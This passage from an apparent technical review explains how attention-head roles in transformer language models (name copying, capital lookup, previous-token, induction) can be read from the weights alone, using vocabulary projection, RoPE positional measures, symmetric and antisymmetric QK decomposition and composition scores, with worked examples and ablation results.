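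For a causal test, Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by relation score, set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and measured accuracy. They compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. They also measured the damage to control tasks, which they chose so that few of the removed heads implemented the control relations too. Some of the results were:

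| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| | Word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
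| | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.92 |

The results for capitals are impressive because accuracy collapsed while accuracy on the control tasks did not fall. For comparatives and first letters, control accuracy fell too, so those heads also do work unrelated to the label. In the Llama models the effects were often smaller, and removing 54 heads that the table linked to Spanish translation did no harm, though other components may have compensated, as in any ablation.

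In Pythia 12B, 31 heads passed the 15 per cent threshold for capitals, but the experiment removed 75. In Llama-3.1 8B, five passed and the experiment removed 19. The ablations are therefore good evidence that the highest-ranked heads, as a group, matter for the relation. They do not show that 15 per cent is the right threshold, or that every head above it contributes.

### Functions that nobody listed

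A relation score only detects relations the analyst chose to test. A head that links medical terms to parts of the body would get no label if the analyst tested only relations about grammar and geography. The analyst can instead look at the largest entries in the table, as Dar and colleagues did, but these tend to involve tokens with long embedding vectors and may all come from one row. In the four-token example, the two largest entries, 7 and 6, are both in the row for "Paris".

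Elhelo and Geva therefore first look for the tokens that the head amplifies most, using the saliency ratio

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

For "France", "Paris", "Egypt" and "Cairo" the ratios are 2.2, 3.5, 3.2 and 1.6, so the analyst would read the rows for "Paris" and "Egypt", the two most salient tokens. In GPT-2 xl, the mappings found through saliency and the largest entries in the table shared, on average, only 1 per cent of their combined members.

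For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 30 most salient tokens, with the five highest entries in each token's row, and asked it to describe any pattern. It described one for 62 per cent of heads. The share was between 60 and 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and between 20 and 60 per cent in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another links Roosevelt to the 1930s and 1940s and Napoleon to 1800. A head in GPT-2 xl connects words from science fiction, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber", which a researcher would be unlikely to include in a list of relations to test.

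Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads. They found that GPT-4o had correctly judged whether there was a pattern 80 per cent of the time, and that 87 per cent of its mistakes were patterns they could not see. So about 17 per cent of the heads checked got a description of a pattern the students could not see. If the sample resembles the rest, that is more than a quarter of the descriptions. When there was a visible pattern, GPT-4o described it 95 per cent of the time, and fewer than 2 per cent of those descriptions were poor. An analyst could therefore use the descriptions to find candidates, but should check the rows of the table before trusting any one description. The students saw the same extracts from the table as GPT-4o did, so they were judging how well it summarised the table, not how the heads behave on text.

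### Extra heads in GPT-2

Labels read from weights can be partly checked against earlier circuit studies. MAPS gave the expected labels to Wang and colleagues' three name movers and two suppression heads in GPT-2 small. It also assigned similar operations to 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that earlier studies had not reported. These heads may work in circuits for other tasks, as Elhelo and Geva suggest, or they could be false positives.

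False positives seem unlikely for name copying if the label means only that the head can copy names. To get this label in GPT-2 small, a head had to rank the name itself above every other token for at least 20 of 132 names. In a separate count of name copiers, MAPS found 21 besides the three name movers. Six of these were backups that Wang and colleagues had already identified, though MAPS missed one other backup. For the remaining heads, the relation score correlated at 0.94 with what they wrote when they could attend only to the name.

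Whether these heads use this capacity depends on the text. Head 8.11 has a relation score of 0.88. Given the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name in only 23 per cent of cases. When the prompt first gave examples of names being repeated and then asked for another, the figure rose to 92 per cent. Testing only the first prompt would have made the head look like a weak name copier at best. Elhelo and Geva ran their ablations on other models, so it is still unknown whether GPT-2 small needs any of the extra heads.

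Of the 46 heads in GPT-2 medium, 31 copy names and 15 map countries to capitals. The capital labels are less secure, because a head only had to place the capital in the top ten for about seven of 43 countries, and many of the known name copiers in the same model also passed this test. We would expect this if some capital labels were by-products of copying, although a head could also have learned both. Elhelo and Geva have discovered heads with these capacities, but we would need evidence beyond the table to call them newly found parts of a circuit.

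### What the table leaves out

Some omissions are minor. For example, MAPS ignores the value bias, which adds the same vector $b_V W_O U$ to every row and so could change which token ranks first. Elhelo and Geva included that bias when they measured the heads' outputs, and the correlations were still mostly high.

Vocabulary projection also leaves out the later layers, which is a bigger omission. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the method's main limitation is its assumption that intermediate vectors lie in the same space as the output vocabulary. This limitation could explain why MAPS labels few early heads, which may write information for later layers to process instead of promoting tokens directly.

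Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, correct for the later layers by measuring how the model's final vector responds to a small change at the point where a component writes. They average this response over a set of prompts to get a matrix $\bar J$. Applied to a whole head, the correction would give

$$M' = E\,W_{OV}\,\bar J\,U ,$$

and the ordinary table is the special case in which $\bar J$ is the identity. Cui and colleagues tested their readings of individual weight columns by making small changes in nine models and recording the logits. The readings predicted whether a logit would rise or fall 98 per cent of the time, but the exact rankings were much less reliable. Of the 32 tokens predicted to rise most and the 32 predicted to fall most, on average 41 per cent were in the corresponding observed group. The share went from 21 per cent in the earliest layers sampled to 67 per cent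 in the latest. MAPS depends on just this kind of ranking, and it makes no correction at all, so its labels for early heads deserve the least trust.

The correction has two drawbacks. Computing $\bar J$ requires running the model on prompts, so the analysis no longer relies on weights alone. Also, the reading of a single column of a head's output weights can change with the arbitrary choice of the head's internal coordinates. Applying $\bar J$ to the whole OV matrix, as in the formula above, would avoid the second problem.

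Concepts that take several tokens have no row in the table. Elhelo and Geva checked whether scores from single-token words predict what heads do with longer ones, using 11 relations in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons the correlation was no more than 0.05 lower than for single tokens, and in the rest it was at most 0.13 lower. Single-token scores are therefore probably a fair guide for relations like "country to capital", which have both short and long examples, but the test doesn't cover heads that specialise in whole words or phrases. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens. They attend to the word's last token, where earlier layers have usually gathered the meaning of the whole word. When such a head attends to "ane" at the end of "windowpane", it receives a vector that doesn't resemble the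 embedding of "ane".

One way around this is to apply the OV matrix to vectors from a running model. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds up the OV matrices of the strongest concept-copying heads and uses the sum to extract meaning from any stream vector. A similar sum over ordinary induction heads extracts information about spelling. This method uses the weights to interpret the model's activity, so it would be of little help to an auditor who wanted to avoid test inputs.

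Other researchers stay with the weights but give up the rows. Singular value decomposition writes the OV matrix as a sum of simple channels,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i^\top r_i ,$$

where the head reads along the direction $p_i$, writes along $r_i$, and has strength $\sigma_i$ in that channel. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reads heads this way in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) lists the tokens closest to singular vectors to investigate individual heads, including 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2. But reversing the signs of both $p_i$ and $r_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so a list of tokens from one side cannot show whether the head promotes or suppresses them. For 10.7, a suppression head, that is the main thing one would want to know. The same limitation applies to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via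 the Projection Kernel* (2026), which ranks tokens by how much of their unembedding vector lies in a head's subspace, since a length has no sign. One has to keep inputs and outputs together, as the rows of $M$ do.

The table also misses idioms and positional features, because they don't reduce to pairs of tokens. Even a perfect table would only describe what a head writes once it attends to a token. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a gated channel. Information passes between two tokens only if they match a strong pair of directions in the QK matrix and the attended token also matches a strong input direction of the OV matrix. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likewise distinguishes the channels that a model's weights permit from those that a particular prompt uses. Most rows of a head's table may describe tokens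 that the head seldom attends to, and finding out which ones requires the QK matrix.

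## Reading where a head looks

An analyst can read what a head writes by passing one vector at a time through its OV matrix. Where the head attends is harder to read, because an attention score depends on two vectors, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. After the first layer, both vectors contain whatever earlier layers have written at those positions. Under RoPE, the score also changes with the distance between the two positions.

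A token's score alone is a poor guide to how much attention it receives, because softmax divides by a sum that depends on the whole text. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0. The first token receives 94 per cent of the attention. If the other nine score 7 instead, it receives 1.5 per cent. According to *positional kernels of attention heads*, a LessWrong post about GPT-2, this sum is fairly stable for some heads but reflects the surrounding text, so reading where a head looks requires some information about typical inputs as well as the weights.

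The first layer is the easiest case, since its heads receive only token embeddings and position information. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split GPT-2's first-layer scores into six terms. Four are the combinations of token and position described earlier, and two come from the query bias. They could also compute LayerNorm's scale factor, which is unknown in later layers, because in the first layer it depends only on the token and its position. In head 0.7, the earlier token that scores highest for "iens" is "sap", as in "sapiens", and the top five for "Jackson" include "Peter" and "Michael". The head's token scores ranked tokens that belong before the current one above other tokens 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together,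 the two effects would help the model reassemble words that the tokenizer has split, and Kamoda and colleagues found both without running the model.

In later layers, dictionary features can replace the embeddings. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* tries this on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, again without running the model, and reports that the QK tables were generally harder to interpret than the OV tables. The dictionary comes from earlier runs on text, so this method does not rely on the weights alone.

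### What a positional head needs

A previous-token head must give its highest score to distance 1, regardless of the words. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a RoPE head can do this. Every token gets the same key, and every query is that key turned by one step, so the rotations align them when the attended token is one place back. In the fastest plane, which turns one radian per token, the score at distance $\Delta$ is then proportional to $\cos(\Delta - 1)$. The next plane turns 0.75 radians per token in a head with 64 dimensions.

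| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest plane only | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Two fastest planes | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.75 |

With one plane, a token seven places back scores nearly as high as the previous token, because the plane makes almost a full turn between them. The second plane removes this near-tie. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number then makes the attention as sharp as needed. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding cannot learn the pattern. Their proof uses repeated tokens, which such a head cannot tell apart by position. In Gemma 7B, the two first-layer heads that used the fast planes most were positional, with one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token.

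Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) give general definitions of positional and symbolic attention in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on an input if rearranging the attended vectors leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the vectors. They prove that a head can do both at once only if it attends evenly to all earlier tokens. Many heads do neither exactly. For example, Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe, but only when the apostrophe is the previous token.

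A bias-free head can act symbolically on every possible input, but it cannot act positionally on every possible input unless all its scores are zero. Reversing the sign of an attended vector reverses the sign of its score, so if $x$ scores 10 at some position, $-x$ scores $-10$ there. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) notes that the keys have to point the same way for attention to depend only on position. A bias-free head can get such keys only if the stream vectors share a component.

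Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced this common part in a Llama-style model with 127 million parameters. Head 1.8 put 0.99 of its attention on the previous token. When they set the output of the first MLP to zero, that share fell to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average over text, which is the same vector at every position, the share was 1.00. Setting the first attention layer to zero also gave a share of 1.00. So this head is a previous-token head only because an MLP in an earlier layer supplies a constant vector.

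Many heads seem to have queries and keys that hardly vary. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on saving memory during long reasoning, compares the length of a head's average query or key, before rotation, with the average length of the individual vectors. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio exceeded 0.95 for about 90 per cent of heads. Putting the average query and key into the RoPE formula gives a predicted curve of score against distance. Across the heads of three models, this curve had an average correlation above 0.5 with the real scores. The averages came from running the model on sample text, so estimating a head's preferred distances this way still requires some information beyond the weights, though fairly little.

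### The ratio of position to content

Bento asks a narrower question that the weights can answer, which is how much a head's scores could change with distance. In the split given earlier, the score at distance $\Delta$ has a fixed part with matrix $W_{QK}$ and a positional part with matrix $P(\Delta) = W_Q[R(\Delta)-I]W_K^\top$. The invariant $\rho$ compares their squared sizes:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F^2}.$$

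Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to the model's context length. RoPE's rotation speeds fall by a constant factor from one plane to the next, so distances that grow by a constant factor cover fast and slow planes about equally. Changing the weights in a way that preserves a RoPE head's function does not change $\rho$.

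Take the two-dimensional head from the discussion of symmetries, and suppose that its only plane makes a quarter turn per token. Its fixed matrix and the positional part at distance 1 are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 7 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P(1) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -9 \\ -8 & -12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries add up to 110 and 290, a ratio of 2.64. At distance 2 the plane has made a half turn, which reverses every score, and the ratio is 4. At distances 4 and 8 the plane is back where it started, so the ratio is 0. Averaging over the four distances gives $\rho = 1.66$.

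Bento proves that, if $W_{QK}$ is not zero, $\rho$ is zero exactly when $P(\Delta)$ is zero at every sampled distance. Each term in the average is the sum of the squared entries of $P(\Delta)$ divided by the same positive number, so the average is zero only if every entry is zero at every sampled distance. The score is then $x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^\top$ at all of those distances, for any pair of stream vectors. Conversely, if the score at a sampled distance equals the score at distance zero for every pair of vectors, then $x_i P(\Delta)\,x_j^\top$ is always zero, and choosing vectors with a single non-zero coordinate shows that each entry of $P(\Delta)$ is zero.

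$\rho$ describes only the distances we sample. If we had sampled only distances 4 and 8 in the example, $\rho$ would be 0, even though the head's scores change completely at distance 1. This extreme case is artificial, because real RoPE planes never return exactly to their starting point at a whole number of tokens, but the limitation applies to real heads too.

If the planes of a head read from unrelated directions, $\rho$ is roughly an average of $2 - 2\cos(\omega\Delta)$, where $\omega$ is a plane's speed and planes that contribute more to the fixed score get more weight. A plane that barely turns over the context adds almost nothing to $\rho$, so a low $\rho$ mostly indicates that the head relies on slow planes, where Barbero and colleagues would expect content matching. From the same formula, I get a baseline of about 1 for random weights in a head with 64 dimensions, standard RoPE speeds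 and distances up to 2,048. Bento compares heads only with other heads in the same model, so the results do not show whether the heads with low values are also below this baseline.

The ratio also counts every direction of the stream equally, but real streams have strong constant components. A positional part that is small overall could have a large effect if it acts on those components, and a large one could have little effect if it acts on directions the stream rarely uses. This is a good reason to treat $\rho$ as a measure of capacity, as Bento does.

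### From a correlation to a label

Bento computed $\rho$ for every head in four RoPE models without biases and compared it with induction scores on repeated random sequences.

| Model | Rank correlation | Lowest-$\rho$ share containing the ten strongest induction heads | Concentration of those ten in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | 14% | 7 times |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | 7% | 14 times |
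| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | 17% | 6 times |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | 30% | 3 times |

The direction of these correlations makes sense, because an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs, and a score that changed a lot with distance would get in the way. But the correlations are too weak for labelling individual heads. In Mistral-7B, a cut-off that keeps the ten strongest induction heads flags about 307 of the 1,024 heads, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged heads are among those ten. Weaker induction heads would raise that share somewhat. If about 3 per cent of Mistral's heads are induction heads, as Crosbie and Shutova found in Llama-3-8B, there are about 31 of them, and they would make up at most about 10 per cent of the flagged heads.

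The cut-off is also a problem, because the 7 per cent for TinyLlama and the 30 per cent for Mistral both come from looking at behavioural scores, which someone working from weights alone would not have. Using TinyLlama's cut-off on Mistral would miss at least one of the ten heads, and perhaps most of them.

Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is not sufficient because a duplicate-token head or a name mover also matches content and could have a low $\rho$. The claim that it is necessary fits the four models only if "low" includes values up to the 30th percentile. Bento does not report whether the correlation holds among heads in the same layer, so part of it could reflect depth. It also does not test whether a high $\rho$ picks out previous-token heads.

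$\rho$ may still be useful for sorting heads into broad groups. Bento used it to choose which heads to adjust with YaRN, a method that modifies RoPE so a model can handle longer texts. On 512-token texts, applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of heads with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 5.44 without YaRN, 162.96 with all heads adjusted and 130.34 with only that half adjusted. Bento did not test a random half, so the smaller increases may come from adjusting fewer heads rather than from choosing them by $\rho$.

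### Symmetric and directional parts

A different way to read the QK matrix is to split it into two parts:

$$W_{\mathrm{sym}} = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\big), \qquad W_{\mathrm{anti}} = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\big).$$

The symmetric part gives two vectors the same score whichever one attends to the other. The antisymmetric part's score changes sign when the vectors swap roles, so it accounts for all the difference between "$x$ attends to $y$" and "$y$ attends to $x$". We expect a head that attends to similar content to be mostly symmetric, and one that attends in a particular direction along the text to be less so.

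*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) used this split to compare training methods. Models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, had more symmetric QK matrices than models that predict the next token. In BERT's training, either word in a pair can help predict the other, whereas in next-token training only the earlier word helps predict the later one.

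Li applied the split to individual heads and added a second measure, based on eigenvalues. A real eigenvalue corresponds to stretching or flipping a direction, while a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation. With $\lambda_r$ for the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, the two measures are

$$f_{\mathrm{anti}} = \frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{anti}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F}, \qquad D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

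I will call them the antisymmetric fraction and the rotational share. Both run from 0 to 1, and neither changes if we rotate the whole stream. Three small matrices show how they differ:

| $W_{QK}$ | Eigenvalues | Antisymmetric fraction | Rotational share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 7 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ | 10 and −3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 2 | 0.62 | 0 |
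| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $1 \pm 2i$ | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The matrix in the middle row is strongly directional but does not rotate anything, so only the antisymmetric fraction detects its asymmetry.

A random head scores well above zero on both measures. Squared size in a large random matrix divides about equally between its symmetric and antisymmetric parts, so the antisymmetric fraction is about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707. Li calculated baselines for GPT-2 small by keeping each head's singular values (its strengths in different directions) and randomising the directions. This gave 0.707 for the antisymmetric fraction and 0.608 for the rotational share. A head with an antisymmetric fraction of 0.5 is therefore much more symmetric than chance. All but three of the model's 144 heads differed clearly from the baseline on at least one measure.

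In GPT-2, heads with a higher antisymmetric fraction tended to have higher previous-token scores (rank correlation 0.47) and lower duplicate-token scores (−0.59). Induction heads also tended to be more symmetric (−0.50), although Li had predicted that they would be directional because they look back for a token that came after an earlier match.

The two-head mechanism explains why the prediction failed. The previous-token head handles the step from A to B, so the induction head only has to find a match. Li noted this possibility in the analysis plan before computing the correlations, so the explanation is not purely after the fact. But induction heads and duplicate-token heads both look symmetric, so we may be able to use the split to identify a head that matches content, but not to tell which of these two roles it has.

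Weights also allow more kinds of directional attention than heads normally use. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, compared the antisymmetric part of the weights with the antisymmetric part of the attention scores on six texts, using 1,776 heads from five models. The effective rank of each part is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. Averaged per layer, it was 2 to 7 times higher in the weights than in the scores. Six texts can't show everything a head does, but a gap this large is a reason not to assume that a head uses every pattern its weights allow.

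### The same role under different position schemes

The table gives the numbers for Li's seven-model comparison. It shows each measure's correlation with the previous-token score. It then shows where the five strongest previous-token heads rank by rotational share within their own model, given as the median of their five percentiles.

| Model | Position scheme | Correlation, antisymmetric fraction | Correlation, rotational share | Percentile of top five heads |
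|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 0.47 | 0.29 | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 0.08 | 0.28 | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 0.35 | 0.41 | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.13 | 0.25 | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% of dimensions | 0.57 | 0.62 | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% of dimensions | 0.31 | 0.60 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | 0.32 | 0.38 | 79 |

The rotational share correlates positively with the previous-token score in all seven models, but in the four models without RoPE, the strongest previous-token heads are among the least rotational. The positive correlations in those four models must come from the other heads, most of which hardly attend to the previous token. A positive correlation over all heads therefore does not show that the few actual previous-token heads are rotational.

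The split fits how each scheme supplies position. Matching learned position vectors is much like matching content, and ALiBi doesn't require the QK matrix to handle position, whereas RoPE makes the head use rotations. The three RoPE models ranked above the other four whether Li used the top one, three, five or ten heads. The probability of a perfect split by chance is 1 in 35, or 0.029, the lowest possible for seven models divided into groups of three and four.

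In the Pythia models, the strongest previous-token heads have a rotational share of around 0.6, close to the random baseline, while the median head has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. These previous-token heads rank high because most other heads have become less rotational than chance. A head that training had barely changed would presumably rank high too, so a high percentile is weak evidence for the previous-token label unless something else shows that the head has learned anything.

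### Removing the directional part

Li tested whether heads in GPT-2 need the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of their QK matrices by removing one part from one head at a time and measuring the rise in loss on ordinary text. When Li removed the symmetric part, the rises added up to 2.60 over all heads. When Li removed the antisymmetric part, they added up to 0.39, and no single head accounted for more than 0.02 of that.

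On repeated random sequences, a few heads mattered much more. Removing the antisymmetric part of induction head 5.1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, and doing the same to previous-token head 4.11 raised it by about half. For two other induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, the loss rose by only about 0.03. Li found that none of the spectral numbers, not even the size of the antisymmetric part, predicted which heads needed that part. The correlations were all about 0.1 or weaker.

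In RoPE models, there is a more specific part to remove. The score from each plane is a mixture of a cosine of the distance, which is the same forwards and backwards, and a sine, which changes sign. For the idealised previous-token head above,

$$\cos(\Delta - 1) = 0.54\cos\Delta + 0.84\sin\Delta .$$

Without the sine term, the score is $0.54\cos\Delta$, which is highest at distance 0, so the head would attend to the current token instead of the previous one. Li removed the sine terms from every head of the three RoPE models, one head at a time. In Pythia-410m, the largest effect came from head 5.2, the strongest previous-token head of the model's 384, where the removal raised loss on the induction test from 0.52 to 2.24. In Pythia-1.4B, the head with the largest effect ranked first for previous-token attention, and the loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11. In Llama-3-8B, the head with the largest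 effect ranked second, and the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.91.

This is strong evidence that those three heads use RoPE's rotations to find the previous token and that induction depends on them. It doesn't extend to every head with the same label. Other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads can do the same job. In Llama, the strongest previous-token head is in the first layer and did not have the largest effect.

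### When the signature appears

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so Li could check whether a head's role can be read from its weights before the head starts to perform it. Li used 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. In each model, Li identified the previous-token head at the final checkpoint and traced it back through the earlier ones. For each head, Li measured the phase share, the fraction of its RoPE-dependent weight in the sine terms. Random weights give a phase share of 0.5.

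At the start, all heads were at the random baselines. By step 512, the eventual previous-token head of each model already put 0.37 of its attention on the previous token, but its phase share was only at the 3rd or 4th percentile. By step 1,000, that attention had risen to 0.95 and the phase share to the 90th percentile or above. The study had no checkpoint between these two steps, so it cannot show which changed first. Before the behaviour formed, the phase share did not reliably identify the future previous-token head. Li had registered this question in advance.

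The difference in rotational share took much longer to develop. The median head's share fell from 0.61 to 0.40 in Pythia-410m and to 0.45 in Pythia-160m, while the previous-token heads kept their rotation. Most of the drop came after the previous-token head was working, so a percentile cut-off tuned on a finished model could fail on an early checkpoint that already has the behaviour. The signature also does not seem to be required, since small models that Li trained with the sine terms suppressed still learned to attend to the previous token.

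### Sorting heads by singular values

*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025), a LessWrong post, is more exploratory. It groups heads into six clusters by the distribution of their QK matrix's squared singular values, after removing differences in overall size. The heads come from Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The average distribution in each cluster closely fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves, but the post doesn't explain why. It also leaves to future work whether heads in the same cluster do similar things.

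There is a reason to doubt that the clusters will match the roles discussed here. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

both have singular values 1 and 1. With the matrix on the left, each vector gets a high score with itself, as a duplicate-token head would need. With the one on the right, a vector's score with itself is always zero. Singular values record how strongly a head responds but not which query directions it pairs with which key directions. Li's random baseline keeps the singular values and scrambles exactly that pairing, so the taxonomy would put a trained head and its scrambled version in the same cluster. In RoPE models, the QK matrix also gives only the scores at distance zero, while $\rho$ at least compares several distances. The clusters may still help with other questions, such as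 which heads spread their capacity over many directions, but they need a comparison with behaviour before anyone uses them as labels.

### Moving labels to another architecture

"Matches content" is the QK label most likely to carry over to other models. Induction heads looked symmetric in GPT-2, and Li found the same general pattern in Pythia and, more weakly, in Llama. The strongest induction heads in Bento's four models had low $\rho$, a different measure that is consistent with this pattern. The cut-off still has to be set from each model's own heads. The label should stay this broad because calling such a head an induction head also requires knowing what an earlier head has written into its keys.

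The label "previous-token head" needs recalibrating whenever the position scheme changes, because the strongest heads move from the bottom quarter of the rotational scale to the top quarter. Computing the position terms directly, as Kamoda and colleagues did, is better for learned positions in the first layer. With ALiBi, the analyst should start from each head's fixed slope. The quantity $\rho$ is defined only for RoPE, and it ignores key biases, which could supply the constant that a positional head needs.

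The right symmetry threshold also depends on the training method. BERT-style models are more symmetric overall, so a threshold from GPT-2 would label too many of their heads as content matchers.

Some newer designs change the score itself. In *Through the Bottleneck*, Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) studied a 114-million-parameter model with multi-head latent attention, the design behind DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3. Each head has 48 dimensions for content, whose keys come from a compressed version of the stream, and 16 rotated dimensions for position. The score is the sum of a content term and a position term. Although this should make the two easier to tell apart, the model normalises the compressed vector before computing the content keys, so the balance between them depends on the input and a ratio of weight sizes no longer captures it. The compressed vectors also carry some information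 about position. A simple classifier was right 13 to 22 per cent of the time about which of 16 stretches of the text a vector came from, where chance is about 6 per cent. Before $\rho$ or Li's measures are used to audit such a model, someone should adapt them and check the results against what its heads do.

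## Reading how heads connect

Some roles cannot be identified from a single head's matrices. An induction head, unlike a duplicate-token head, matches content that an earlier head wrote into its keys. To tell the two apart from weights, we have to check whether the head reads from the directions of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to.

### Query, key and value composition

Suppose an earlier head $w$ attends to a position with stream vector $u$ and so writes $u\,W_{OV}^{w}$. A later head $r$ can receive this output in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition.

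| Composition | Where the output enters | Resulting term |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the later head's query | $u\,W_{OV}^{w}\,W_{QK}^{r}\,x_j^\top$ |
| Key | the later head's key | $x_i\,W_{QK}^{r}\,(W_{OV}^{w})^\top u^\top$ |
| Value | what the later head copies | $u\,W_{OV}^{w}\,W_{OV}^{r}$ |

Query and key composition change where the later head attends. With value composition, the two heads act like one "virtual" head whose OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{w}W_{OV}^{r}$. For example, two previous-token heads in a row can copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

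Each term contains a product of two matrices, one from each head. The composition score is the size of this product divided by the sizes of the two matrices. For key composition it is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{r}\,(W_{OV}^{w})^\top\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{r}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{w}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The scores for query and value composition use the other two products. All three run from 0 to 1, and changing a head's internal coordinates does not affect them.

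Take an invented model whose stream has four coordinates. The first two describe the current token and the last two are free. A previous-token head copies the first pair into the second pair, an induction head compares its own first pair with the second pair at other positions, and a duplicate-token head compares first pairs with first pairs:

$$W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}} = W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{\mathrm{dup}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

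The previous-token head writes to exactly the coordinates that the induction head's keys read. The product $W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}})^\top$ has two entries of 1, so its size is $\sqrt2$. Both factors have size $\sqrt2$, which gives a score of $\sqrt2/2$, or 0.71. For the duplicate-token head, the product and the score are both zero. The query-composition score between the previous-token head and the induction head is also zero, so the two heads connect only through the keys.

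The score doesn't depend on sign. If we reversed the sign of the previous-token head's OV matrix, the score would still be 0.71, but the induction head would give its lowest attention scores to the matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore also checked the eigenvalues of the combined matrix in a two-layer model without MLPs. For the induction heads, these were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if the heads give high attention scores to matching tokens.

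### Finding the previous-token head

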